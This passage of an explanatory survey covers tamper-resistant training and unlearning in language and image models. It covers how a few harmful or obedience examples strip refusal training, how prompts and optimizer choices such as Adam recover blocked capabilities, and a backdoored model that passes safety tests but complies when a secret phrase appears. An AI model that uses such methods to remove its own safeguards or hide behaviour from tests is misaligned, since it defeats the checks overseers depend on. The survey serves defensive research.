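Real models seem to have a similar structure. According to *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026), harmless and hazardous scientific questions use the same technical vocabulary, so a model represents them similarly in its early and middle layers and differently mostly in the deeper ones. A change near the output could then lower the harmful score while leaving an attacker most of what they need to restore it. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) adds that the two kinds of knowledge share concepts and causal structure, and that unlearning might damage neighbouring knowledge.

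The problem is more serious for some tasks than for others. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* gives coding as an example of a skill that is highly valuable for legitimate work and also useful for offensive cyber operations. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether data filtering can separate offensive hacking from defensive security. Other pairs of harmful and legitimate tasks overlap much less.

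### Simulating the fine-tune

A developer can lower a fixed model's score on a harmful task by calculating the loss on that task and using its gradient to adjust the weights. Lowering the score after fine-tuning is harder, because the developer needs to know how changing the weights now will affect the result of a later training run. Deng and colleagues say that this result has no closed-form solution and that they know of no formula that reliably predicts it. They therefore simulate the fine-tune, measure how well it worked, and adjust the starting weights to make it less effective.

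Simulating attacks takes a lot of compute. If a developer makes 1,000 adjustments and simulates a 500-step attack for each one, the simulations take 500,000 steps. PATCHER reduces this by using each simulated attack for many adjustments. With 50 adjustments per attack, the same 1,000 adjustments would take 10,000 steps.

Short simulations of the attack take less compute but can give the defender an inaccurate slope. The PATCHER paper proves an upper limit on the error in that slope, and the limit grows with the number of steps the simulation leaves out. Even a full-length simulation leaves some error, because the method doesn't trace the effect of each weight back through the whole training run. The proof also assumes that the defender knows the attacker's dataset and learning rate, which a real defender won't know.

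Very simple models do have a formula for where the attacker will end up. In the model with one weight, for example, the error halves at every step. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (2025) uses theory in a similar way for linear models. The condition number is the ratio of the loss's steepest curvature to its gentlest. For a bowl-shaped loss and a standard learning rate, a high condition number weakens the guarantee that gradient descent will progress quickly.

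Nguyen and colleagues object that losing this guarantee does not make training slow. For example, a model with two weights and a loss of ½(1000*a*² + *b*²) has a condition number of 1,000. At a learning rate of 0.001, an attacker who starts at *a* = 0, *b* = 1 needs 693 steps to halve the error, but one who starts at *a* = 1, *b* = 0 reaches the minimum in a single step.

Nguyen and colleagues derive lower bounds on the remaining loss as well, but these depend on how steep the loss is at the points the attacker passes through, which the developer can know exactly only by running the fine-tune. The bounds also assume a bowl-shaped loss, which language models don't have. A developer can use the theory to get ideas for what to try, but still needs simulation to find out whether they worked.

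### What testing can establish

A developer can measure a fixed model's score quite precisely. WMDP has 3,668 questions, so a score of 26% on the full test has a statistical margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. The value of best(*θ*) has no comparable margin, because it is a maximum over fine-tuning procedures and there is no complete list of them. Six learning rates, five optimizers, four batch sizes, four training lengths, three ways of initialising the last layers and ten datasets already make 14,400 combinations.

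Many fine-tuning attacks would give nearly the same result, but according to Casper and colleagues, nobody yet knows which ones a tester can safely skip. They say that testing every attack would take too much computation, and that defences which withstand some attacks fail against others. Defence papers often report resistance to thousands of harmful examples, but outside testers have typically needed no more than several hundred training steps to break the defences.

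Tamirisa and colleagues, who criticise other work for testing against small sets of attacks, tested their own method against up to 26. They added some of these after finding attacks that broke earlier versions, so the testing was useful, but it can't show that no successful attack remains. If 26 attacks drawn at random had all failed, the share of attacks that succeed could still be as high as 11%, at the 95% confidence level. Attackers also look for attacks that work instead of choosing them at random.

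### Prompts can also recover knowledge

Even a fixed capability is hard to remove. In *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025) applied six unlearning methods to three models, then tried to recover the lost answers without changing the weights. They added a short instruction to each question telling the model to focus on certain keywords. Averaged over the six methods, this recovered 51% of the answers about news articles and 31% of those about the Harry Potter books. They chose the keywords using the model from before unlearning, which an ordinary user might not have, so these figures are probably on the high side. More aggressive unlearning made the models worse at other tasks.

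*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) also reports that low accuracy on direct questions doesn't show that knowledge is gone. Questions that require a model to combine several facts often recovered more of it than direct questions did.

Researchers disagree about whether prompts can recover unlearned knowledge. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) counts knowledge as erased if no prompt can bring it back, even if light fine-tuning can, and it classifies two unlearning methods, RMU and NPO, as erasing knowledge in this sense. The results from Zhang and colleagues fit this classification fairly well for RMU, where keywords recovered only about 10% of the news answers and 14% of the book answers, but not for NPO, where keywords recovered around 70% of the news answers.

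A user can also supply the missing knowledge. *UnUnlearning* (2024) argues that even perfect unlearning can't stop a model from using information that somebody puts in the prompt. Casper and colleagues cite a model that was trained without material on biological threats but could still answer questions about them when given a text containing the answers.

These findings make the two problems more similar. Once prompts are taken into account, removing a fixed capability means keeping the model's score under the limit for every possible prompt, and no developer can test every prompt either. The fine-tuning problem is still larger, because someone who has the weights can use all the same prompts and also fine-tune the model.

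### Raising the cost may be enough

To provide weak resistance, a block only has to make harmful fine-tuning too expensive for the attacker. A developer who accepts this standard has to defeat only the procedures that fit the attacker's budget, rather than every possible procedure.

The cost has to rise a long way before it deters an attacker, though. Casper and colleagues note that thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. If an attack costs $30, a defence that makes it take a hundred times as long raises the cost to $3,000, which a funded team could easily afford. They also say it is unclear how much the need for training data would hinder an attacker.

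A fine-tune is probably easiest to block when the data it needs is scarce. If an attacker has to teach a model something new and only a few hundred relevant examples exist, more computing power won't make up for the shortage. Scarce data helps defenders only if the model really lacks the knowledge.

A fine-tune is also easier to block when the attacker has a small budget. Someone who can afford only three training runs will probably use common settings, and the developer can test most of those in advance.

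Narrow tasks are easier to block because the defender can specify exactly what to block, collect data for it and choose permitted tasks that overlap with it less. Henderson and colleagues had these advantages when they blocked gender identification while preserving the model's ability to identify professions. After fine-tuning, their blocked model did about as well on the harmful task as a randomly initialized one at every dataset size they tried. But the model was very small, and they leave larger models, related datasets and stronger attackers to future work.

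## Refusal training and how little fine-tuning removes it

Developers train most chat models to decline harmful requests, using example refusals or people's ratings of different answers. In October 2023, researchers showed that a fine-tune costing less than 20 cents could undo most of this training.

### Ten examples

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested the 7-billion-weight chat version of Llama 2, which anyone could download, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune only through OpenAI's online service. They collected 330 harmful requests covering 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded every answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers that got a 5.

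The experiments used three kinds of fine-tuning data: openly harmful examples, examples that trained the model to put obedience first but contained no harmful content, and public datasets of ordinary instructions and answers.

| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama 2, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
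| 10 obedience examples (worst result) | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Ordinary instructions, first dataset | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Ordinary instructions, second dataset | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The attack on Llama 2 took five training steps with ten harmful examples. The test requests didn't overlap with the training examples, so the models had not just memorised answers.

An answer can break the rules badly enough to get a grade of 5 without being useful to someone who wants to do harm, since a badly damaged model might comply with every request and get most of the answers wrong.

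### TamperBench

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured both compliance and usefulness. They ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion weights, mostly from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Six of the attacks fine-tune on harmful examples, two fine-tune on harmless text, and one leaves the weights unchanged. They tried 40 combinations of settings for each pairing of model and fine-tuning attack, since a safeguard that survives one learning rate may fail at another.

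StrongREJECT, an automatic grader, scored each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1. A refusal gets 0, and an answer that complies scores higher the more specific and convincing it is. The researchers measured usefulness with questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard general-knowledge test with ten options per question. They discarded every run in which the model lost more than 10% of its original MMLU-Pro score, then reported the most harmful of the rest. A model that started at 45%, for example, had to score at least 40.5%. Without this rule, the most harmful version of one Qwen model fell from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro, which would make it a poor assistant for any purpose.

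Even with the rule, at least one attack took every model above 0.74. Undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmful examples worked almost as well as the most effective attack, averaging 0.82 against 0.84.

The list also included pretrained models without refusal training, which allows a rough estimate of how much resistance that training adds. After the malicious attacks, Llama 3 refused about 10% of harmful requests whether or not it had been through Meta's post-training. The post-trained version's answers were slightly more specific and convincing, probably because it followed instructions better. By contrast, post-trained Qwen3 models scored somewhat lower after the attacks than their pretrained counterparts, though their worst cases were close.

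Small models looked more resistant, but mainly because their harmful answers were lower in quality. In a smaller set of tests, Qwen3 with 32 billion weights scored 0.88 and Llama 3 with 70 billion scored 0.93, so larger size doesn't seem to protect a model. A second grader gave lower scores, but the main patterns held.

Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama 3 with defences that other researchers had added. TAR, a form of tamper-resistant training, worked best, lowering the worst case from 0.88 to 0.76. But the TAR model scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model.

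Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves, each to three models. Four barely changed the average score under malicious attack. Two others lowered the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to 7–9%, slightly worse than guessing, and the attacks still restored most of the harmfulness.

They had used each defence's published default settings, and better settings might have helped, so they tuned two of the defences against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. In the best case, tuning brought the score after this attack down from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, neither defence kept any model's score below 0.82. These defences may therefore give some protection to a hosted service, where an attacker has to hide a few harmful examples among harmless ones, but they offer little once somebody has the weights.

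*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports that some safeguards built to withstand harmful fine-tuning also fail against cheaper attacks that involve no training.

### Measuring the whole attack

TamperBench compares models after an attack, but two models can end up with the same score after holding out for very different lengths of time. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, propose a measure that covers the whole run, the tamper resistance integral:

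TRI = ∫ *S*(*t*) × *C*(*t*) d*t*, from step 0 to step *T*

*S* is a safety score and *C* a capability score, both between 0 and 1. Multiplying them prevents a safe but useless model from scoring high. If capability stays at 0.6 while safety drops from 0.7 to 0.3 when the safeguard fails, the product drops from 0.42 to 0.18. Over a 500-step attack, a model whose safeguard fails at step 400 averages 0.37, and one whose safeguard fails at step 50 averages 0.20, although both finish in the same state.

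In their tests, Dahlgren and Muhamed defined safety as the share of WMDP biology questions the model got wrong, so their scores measure hazardous knowledge, not refusals. The highest-ranked of the 11 models was Microsoft's small Phi-3 model, which had no added defence and scored 0.358. The model defended with TAR came last because it had lost so much of its general ability. A version of Llama 3 with another defence scored 0.321, against 0.316 for an undefended Llama 3.1. Dahlgren and Muhamed present this as the defence outperforming the baseline, but the two start from different models, and a gap of 0.005 is too small to be meaningful with only 100 questions per test.

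The formula would also work for refusals, with *S* as the share of harmful requests the model declines. But the researchers checked their models only every 100 steps, and a safeguard like Llama 2's can largely fail within five steps, so measuring refusals would require much more frequent checks.

### Losing refusals by accident

The ordinary datasets that Qi and colleagues used contained nothing designed to weaken refusals. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect with far less data. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-weight chat version of Llama 3.1 on 100 harmless examples, and the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. Training the model on 10,000 extra refusal examples beforehand brought the starting rate to zero, but 100 harmless examples still raised it to 59.6%.

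These figures probably overstate the danger to a careful user. Guo and colleagues updated every weight, and the same run lowered the model's MMLU score from 69% to 55%. That is a loss of a fifth, about twice the relative loss that TamperBench allows on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the test. When they used LoRA instead, the model answered only 2.4% of harmful requests and kept nearly all of its MMLU score. Qi and colleagues likewise found that larger learning rates and smaller batches than officially recommended generally reduced safety more.

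LoRA doesn't always preserve refusals. After training on 5,000 harmless examples, the LoRA version of Llama 3.1 answered 45% of harmful requests, although a Qwen model given the same treatment answered only 9%. The effect of training on 800 phenotype codes would therefore depend on the hospital's model and settings, and the hospital would have to test for harmful answers to measure it. A few test questions might miss the problem, because the damage varies by topic. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, harmless fine-tuning weakened refusals about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning more than others.

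Some researchers attribute the loss of refusal to particular examples in the harmless data, whose gradients conflict with it. Guo and colleagues tested this by choosing the 100 examples that conflicted least. The harmful answer rate was 53% with one selection method and 67% with another, compared with 76% for a random 100, so choosing the data carefully helps but leaves most of the problem. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, find that even fine-tuning methods designed to preserve safety face a trade-off between safety and capability, which depends partly on how similar the datasets are.

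Well-meaning users can repair the damage with a small number of refusal examples. Ten brought the rate of harmful responses back to zero after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000.

### A thin change over intact knowledge

Ten examples can't teach a model how to commit fraud, write malware and build weapons. In a policy brief for Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), the 2023 team concluded that their fine-tuning had removed the guardrails and revealed behaviour that was already there. In the terms used earlier, the fine-tuning elicited these capabilities.

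*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) argues that safety training is easy to undo because it mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. This is plausible because an ordinary pretrained model will usually continue an answer that begins with an apology as a refusal, so training only has to change the opening. When the model gives the right first token a probability of 99%, the loss on that token is about 0.014 bits. The slope of the loss is then close to zero, so training does very little to change the rest of the answer.

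Guo and colleagues looked for this inside a version of Llama 3.1 with extra refusal training. At each layer, they measured how strongly the model's internal state favoured starting its response with a refusing word over a complying one. Before the harmless fine-tune, the refusal signal was stronger in the late layers. Afterwards, it still rose through the layers, but the compliance signal rose earlier and higher and outweighed it.

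They then copied the original model's internal state at the last layer into the fine-tuned model, which restored 96.9% of its preference for refusing. After the last layer, a model does little except turn its internal state into word probabilities, so copying the state there was bound to restore most of the original answer. Copying at earlier layers had less effect, which is more informative because it suggests that the important changes are near the output.

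Measurements of the weights support this. Guo and colleagues estimated how much small changes to the weights would alter the probability of a refusal. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples made this sensitivity 11 times as high in one block of the last layer, but only 1.2 times as high for answers to science questions.

Other work supports the claim that the knowledge stays intact. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) compared models at different stages of training on sensitive cultural questions. Refusals rose with safety training, but the answers the models still gave were no less accurate. The models may have refused the harder questions, which would raise their accuracy on the rest. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that harmful and harmless answers become easier to tell apart from a model's internal state as the answer gets longer. Information about harm therefore persists well past the first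 few words, even if the trained refusal does not.

There is also a theoretical argument, summarised in *Beyond Safe Data* (2026). If training compresses data into the weights, further fine-tuning should most damage what the model learned from the smallest dataset. Refusal data is far smaller than pretraining data, so further fine-tuning should move the model back towards its pretrained behaviour.

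Researchers don't agree on where refusal sits in a model, which is a problem for the thin-layer account. According to *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026), work from 2024 traced refusal to a single direction, meaning one pattern in the model's internal activity, while a 2025 study found several. That paper points to blocks in the middle of the network, whereas Guo and colleagues found the damage at the end. Both could be right if the middle layers identify a request as one to refuse and the last layers act on it. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites a finding that 5% of a model's neurons account for more than 90% of the causal effect on safety behaviour. But *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cautions that finding such concentrated parts doesn't show that safety as a whole is just a filter added at the end.

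The loss of MMLU accuracy in Llama 3.1 also fits poorly with the idea that harmless fine-tuning disturbs only a thin layer near the output, since general knowledge should then have survived better than it did. Guo and colleagues reply, correctly, that refusals suffered far more than other abilities, but their experiment doesn't separate a specific weakness of refusals from general damage caused by heavy training. The LoRA runs with 100 examples avoided nearly all of the general damage, and the refusals survived too.

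Some behaviours added after pretraining are hard to remove. *Beyond Safe Data* also cites experiments in which deliberately implanted hidden behaviours persisted through several kinds of safety training. So the fact that refusals are added late can't fully explain why fine-tuning removes them so easily. How much the later training acts on the behaviour must also matter.

Developers may be able to make refusals less shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained models in stages and measured how strongly they suppressed harmful text at each position in an answer. Between tokens 20 and 100, suppression was 2.7 times as strong as with a standard method. The researchers credit this with making the models harder to trick at the start of an answer. The stronger suppression might also make refusals survive more fine-tuning, but an attacker with the weights can train the model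 on whole harmful answers, not just their openings.

### What a hosted service can do

A company that fine-tunes models for its customers can screen the training data before training starts. Microsoft does this automatically and stops the job if it finds harmful content above a set severity. How much this helps depends on the filter. Qi and colleagues ran their 100 openly harmful examples through three moderation tools, which flagged 4% to 17% of the requests and 17% to 27% of the answers. GPT-4 flagged all 100 examples. Today's filters are presumably better than those three tools from 2023, but neither the tools nor GPT-4 flagged any of the ten obedience examples, and a filter can't reasonably reject ordinary instructions.

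The provider can also add refusals to the customer's data. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 refusals with 100 harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate after fine-tuning was 23% instead of 92%. With the obedience examples, an equal number of refusals lowered the rate from 87% to 13%. The rate fell less with ordinary instructions, from 32% to about 20%. None of these mixtures restored the original model's safety. Publishers of weights can recommend the same precaution, but attackers will ignore it.

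After training, the provider can test the model before releasing it to the customer. According to OpenAI's customer guide *Supervised fine-tuning*, which lists 13 categories of harm, the company blocks a model if too many of its answers in any one category fail. Such tests can raise false alarms. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer reported that a model for planning data analysis had failed, and that an earlier dataset for the same job, which had once passed, now failed too. OpenAI replied that it had issued an update to stop this from happening again.

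Attackers can also train a model to pass safety tests. Qi and colleagues made a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that gave harmful answers to only 4% of their test requests, but to 63% when the requests contained a secret phrase. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) warns that both the dataset and the finished model can look innocent in such cases. The provider may still catch the misuse later, since it runs the model and can check the answers as customers receive them.

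Stanford HAI's *Can Foundation Models Be Safe When Adversaries Can Customize Them?* (2023) concludes that offering a fine-tuning service brings a closed model's risk profile closer to an open model's. That was fair in 2023, when the attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 took similar effort and, as far as the researchers knew, set off none of OpenAI's safeguards. But the researchers told OpenAI about the attacks before publishing, and OpenAI could then change its checks for every customer, while Meta could not change the copies of Llama 2 that people had already downloaded.

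A provider can stop offering fine-tuning. OpenAI closed its self-serve platform to new organisations on 7 May 2026, and existing customers won't be able to start new fine-tuning jobs from 6 January 2027. OpenAI didn't give safety as the reason in its notice. Models that customers have already fine-tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the models they are based on.

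## Training a model to resist named tasks: MLAC and SOPHON

Refusal training shapes how a model behaves at release, but a few steps of fine-tuning can change that behavior. Some researchers have instead tried to find starting weights that make one named task hard to learn through fine-tuning while leaving the model useful for other things. They use meta-learning, which simulates further training many times and adjusts the model for how it will behave afterward. Meta-learning is usually used to make new tasks easier to learn, as in MAML, a well-known method from 2017 that searches for starting weights from which a model can pick up new tasks in a few steps.

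### Getting an attacker stuck

In the earlier example with one weight, the loss was a simple bowl. Every starting point led to the harmful solution, so a defender could only add distance. A defender has more to work with if the loss has two valleys. Suppose its slope at weight *w* is

(*w* + 1) × (*w* + 0.2) × (*w* − 1)

This loss has a deep valley at *w* = 1, where the model does the harmful task well, and a shallower one at *w* = −1, where it does the task badly. A hilltop at *w* = −0.2 separates them. An attacker who takes small steps from 0 reaches 1, but one who starts at −0.5 reaches −1 and stays there, because the slope at the bottom of a valley is zero.

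The attacker's learning rate matters too. From *w* = −2, a learning rate of 0.1 moves the weight to −1.46 in the first step and then down into the shallow valley. A learning rate of 0.5 moves the weight 2.7 units in one step, over the hill to 0.7, and it then settles at 1. A defender who had simulated only the smaller learning rate might think −2 was a safe place to leave the weight, whereas −0.5 is safe against both rates.

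Henderson and colleagues similarly aim to find weights from which gradient descent easily reaches a good solution to the permitted task but tends to get stuck on the harmful one. They note that an attacker could get around this by resetting part of the network, but would then lose some of the pretraining that made the model worth using.

### How MLAC works

Their method is meta-learned adversarial censoring, or MLAC. It treats the model as a shared body, which turns text into internal features, plus a small output layer for each task. Each round of training has five steps:

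1. Choose a fine-tuning procedure at random from a set that resembles what an attacker might use, and draw new examples of both tasks.
2. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy on the harmful task for *K* steps. This is the inner loop.
3. After each of those steps, measure the copy's loss on a separate batch of harmful-task examples.
4. Change the original model's weights so that these losses go up and the loss on the permitted task goes down. This is the outer loop.
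5. Change the simulated attacker's output layer and learning rate so that the harmful-task losses go down, which makes the attacker stronger in the next round.

If *P* is the loss on the permitted task, *H* the loss on the harmful task and *θ*(*k*) the copy after *k* steps, the outer loop adjusts the released weights *θ* to minimise

*P*(*θ*) − (1/*K*) × [*H*(*θ*(1)) + *H*(*θ*(2)) + … + *H*(*θ*(*K*))]

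The average covers every step of the simulated attack, so a model that does the harmful task well at step 3 but resists at step 16 scores worse than one that resists throughout. The permitted task keeps the outer loop from achieving resistance by ruining the whole model.

### Flipped labels

The outer loop rewards a high loss on the harmful task, but a model can have a high loss and still contain the answer. On a yes-or-no question, a model that gives each answer a probability of 50% has a loss of 1 bit. A model that gives the right answer a probability of only 1% has a loss of 6.6 bits, so the outer loop would reward it more. But swapping that model's two answers would make it right almost every time and cut its loss to about 0.01 bits.

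To rule out this false success, Henderson and colleagues calibrate the copy's output scores before measuring the harmful loss. They apply the linear correction that lowers the loss most, with every coefficient between −1 and 1. Such a correction can swap the two scores, so the flipped model's loss drops to almost zero and flipping no longer improves the outer loop's objective. No such correction helps a model that gives even odds on every question. Its loss stays at 1 bit, so the outer loop now pushes the model toward even odds.

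In the experiments, calibration improved the blocking only modestly. A few steps of simulated fine-tuning can probably undo a swap on their own, which would make calibration mostly unnecessary.

### The biography experiment

Henderson and colleagues used MLAC on BERT-tiny, a miniature version of the language model BERT, to block gender identification from pronoun-neutral biographies while keeping profession identification. They chose to block gender identification partly because a state could use a system that can do this to pick out members of a group it wanted to persecute.

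After 50,000 rounds of MLAC, the researchers tested the model with simulated attacks. Each attacker had a fixed number of labelled biographies and 50 attempts to find good settings. Search software chose the learning rate, batch size, number of steps and layers to freeze, based on the results of earlier attempts. It scored each attempt on the full evaluation set. This favoured the attacker, because a real attacker with little data would not have that set. The researchers repeated the search six times with different random seeds and biographies.

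The block worked because MLAC simulated the attack. Its inner loop simulated only 16 steps of fine-tuning, but the model stayed about as bad at identifying gender as one with random weights even when attackers fine-tuned it for up to 1,000 steps, about 60 times as long.

An older method, adversarial censoring, had no visible effect. It trains an extra layer to predict the forbidden label from the model's internal features, then reverses the gradient to make the features less useful for that prediction. This is equivalent to MLAC with no inner loop and no calibration. It removes information that the extra layer can use during training, and fine-tuning evidently restored it.

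The search did not cover adapters, which are small trainable layers added to a frozen model. Henderson and colleagues leave these to future work. They also leave open whether people could still fine-tune a blocked model for permitted tasks other than the one used in MLAC training. They consider it important to find a way to keep such fine-tuning possible without training on the permitted task in advance.

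### SOPHON

SOPHON applies a similar idea to image models. Deng and colleagues named it after a device in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* that aliens use to hold back science on Earth. They would ideally maximise the loss on the restricted task after fine-tuning, subject to a limit on how much worse the model may get at its original task. That problem is very hard to solve, so they minimise a weighted sum instead:

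−(restricted loss after fine-tuning) + *μ* × (original loss now)

A larger *μ* protects the original task more and blocks the restricted one less.

Training alternates between two kinds of loop. A suppression loop simulates attacks of 50 steps each. For each attack, it draws a learning rate and a batch size from lists of five values, and either keeps the model's last layer or replaces it with a random one. It then changes the starting weights to increase the attacker's errors over the whole run. A reinforcement loop then trains the model on its original task as usual. The researchers repeated this cycle 800 times.

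To calculate exactly how a change in the starting weights affects the end of an attack, the defender has to trace the effect back through all 50 steps, which requires slopes of slopes and a lot of computing. SOPHON instead treats the slope at the end of the attack as if it applied at the start. In the bowl-shaped example, with a learning rate of 0.5, a change in the starting weight shrinks to 1/32 of its size after five steps, so this shortcut would overstate the slope by a factor of 32. The slope's direction is still correct with one weight, but it can also be wrong with millions. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the shortcut may make the method less accurate.

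### Why ordinary losses fail in reverse

A classifier gives each possible label a score and converts the scores into probabilities. The slope of its usual loss, cross-entropy, gets flatter as the model improves, which helps ordinary training settle down. Training the model to fail means increasing that loss, and the slope gets steeper as the loss rises. The table below gives the size of the slope with respect to the correct label's score.

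| Probability of the right label | Cross-entropy | Inverse cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.01 |

When Deng and colleagues tried to maximise cross-entropy, the loss sometimes fluctuated wildly, and in some runs it was no longer a valid number. They therefore minimised inverse cross-entropy, which replaces log *p* with log(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability the model gives the correct label. This still drives *p* towards zero, but the gradient shrinks as *p* approaches zero. They report no instability in more than 200 runs with replacement losses for classifiers.

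Their other replacement loss for classifiers pulls the output towards equal probabilities for all labels. It needs only pictures, while inverse cross-entropy also needs their labels. It also blocks more. With faces labelled by race, inverse cross-entropy can block racial classification and leave other classifications of the same faces possible, but the equal-probability loss blocks every classification of those faces.

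Diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step, have the same problem. They normally learn to predict the noise in a picture, and the slope of their loss grows with the error. SOPHON instead trains the model to predict zero noise on restricted pictures, which makes it useless for removing the noise from them.

Some of SOPHON's results suggest that flipped labels could be a problem for it too. On a task with ten labels, the protected classifier scored only about 1% after 20 passes through the data at the two lowest learning rates, well below the 10% expected from guessing. An attacker could check whether the right label is usually the one to which the model assigns the lowest probability, and SOPHON has no calibration step to prevent that.

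### Results against training from scratch

Deng and colleagues trained CAFormer, an image classifier, on ImageNette, a set of ten easily distinguished kinds of object, and then blocked it from learning five other sets of pictures, one at a time. They split each set's training pictures evenly between the defender and the attacker. The accuracies below are after 20 epochs, or passes through the attacker's data. The last column is the unprotected model's accuracy minus the accuracy of a model trained from scratch, which is the most accuracy an attacker can lose if a block works perfectly.

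| Restricted pictures | From scratch | Unprotected, fine-tuned | SOPHON, fine-tuned | Most the attacker can lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 62.7% | 84.9% | 14.3% | 22.2 points |
| CINIC (a larger set of the same kind) | 51.3% | 74.4% | 8.8% | 23.1 points |
| STL (animals and vehicles) | 46.3% | 71.7% | 11.0% | 25.4 points |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 98.4% | 99.0% | 11.8% | 0.6 points |
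| SVHN (digits in photographs) | 84.8% | 93.2% | 19.6% | 8.4 points |

The protected model did far worse on all five than a model trained from scratch. This matters less for handwritten digits, because an attacker can ignore the protected model, train one from scratch and lose less than a point of accuracy.

On SVHN, the protected model scored exactly 19.6% at every check from the first epoch to the last. It was probably predicting the same class for every image.

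The researchers used the other two restricted sets, both photographs of faces, to test a diffusion model pretrained on everyday objects. After 20 epochs of fine-tuning on celebrity faces, the protected model's loss was 0.705. A model trained from scratch reached 0.614 after one epoch and 0.479 after 20. The protected model's loss on its original pictures rose only from 0.478 to 0.500.

The researchers also blocked CIFAR-10 in three sizes of ResNet and in VGG, both older designs. With CAFormer and the diffusion model, they tested six architectures in total. After fine-tuning, the five classifiers scored between 12% and 18% on CIFAR-10. Protection lowered each one's score on its original task by 3 to 4 points. For ResNet-18, the smallest of the three ResNets, pretraining gave the attacker no advantage even without protection. The unprotected model reached 71.5%, and one trained from scratch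 reached 72.1%.

Deng and colleagues also tested non-transferable learning, an earlier method that makes a model bad at a restricted task without simulating fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned all the weights, the model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 10% to between 84% and 87%, about the same as an unprotected model's. Like adversarial censoring, the method targets only the weights as released, and it did not protect against fine-tuning.

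### Longer attacks and other optimizers

Nearly all these results come from attackers who used Momentum, an optimizer that carries some of its previous movement into each new step. SOPHON works best against Momentum and the closely related Nesterov. The researchers also tried three adaptive optimizers, Adagrad, Adadelta and Adam, which adjust the step size for each weight based on its past gradients. Attacks with these optimizers did much better on CIFAR-10, especially when extended to 50 epochs.

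| Optimizer | From scratch, 20 epochs | Unprotected, 20 epochs | SOPHON, 20 epochs | SOPHON, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 62.2% | 85.0% | 10.6% | not extended |
| Nesterov | 62.6% | 84.9% | 10.4% | not extended |
| Adagrad | 64.2% | 84.6% | 22.2% | 49.8% |
| Adadelta | 64.4% | 87.3% | 56.4% | 78.8% |
| Adam | 63.5% | 89.9% | 50.2% | 75.6% |

With Adadelta and Adam, the attacker got much better results than training from scratch. Measured against the 20-epoch figures, the attacker recovered about 46% of the advantage of pretraining with Adam and about 63% with Adadelta. The Adagrad runs had a standard deviation of 32 points, so some must have overcome the protection while others did not.

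Deng and colleagues describe the protected model as only slightly better than training from scratch, and point out that the attacker needed 40 to 50 epochs instead of three or four. That is a real increase, but 50 epochs here means about 12,500 steps on a small model, which takes little compute, and an attacker who is short of data still gets what they wanted from the pretrained model. The failure against Adam is the most worrying, because SOPHON simulated its attacks with Adam. The simulations lasted 50 steps, and the protected model started to learn after about ten epochs, or 2,500 steps.

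MLAC might also fail against longer attacks. Its attackers stopped at 1,000 steps at most, and an attack on SOPHON that stopped there would have looked like a complete failure with all five optimizers.

Deng and colleagues aim to trap the model in a local optimum that is hard to escape. Rosati and colleagues doubt that this can work in general. They cite theoretical results suggesting that bad local optima are rare in deep networks and may not always exist, that finding one takes an impractical amount of computation, and that gradient descent with added noise can escape them.

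With small batches, one of SOPHON's models stayed at or below 10% through 20,000 updates, so something did impede training. The pattern across optimizers fits a plateau in the loss better than a valley. Where the loss is almost flat, Momentum barely moves, while an adaptive optimizer enlarges its steps until it finds a way down. Rosati and colleagues saw signs of such plateaus in several defences for language models, though they didn't test SOPHON. If SOPHON works the same way, its protection depends on the attacker using an optimizer that handles plateaus badly.

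Large steps may also help an attacker escape. At the highest of five learning rates, still with Momentum, the protected model averaged 39% after 20 epochs, with a standard deviation of 35 points. Some runs evidently escaped, as the weight at −2 did when it jumped over the hill. The unprotected model's results varied just as much at that learning rate and averaged 42%, so an attacker might need several tries.

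### IMMA and erased concepts

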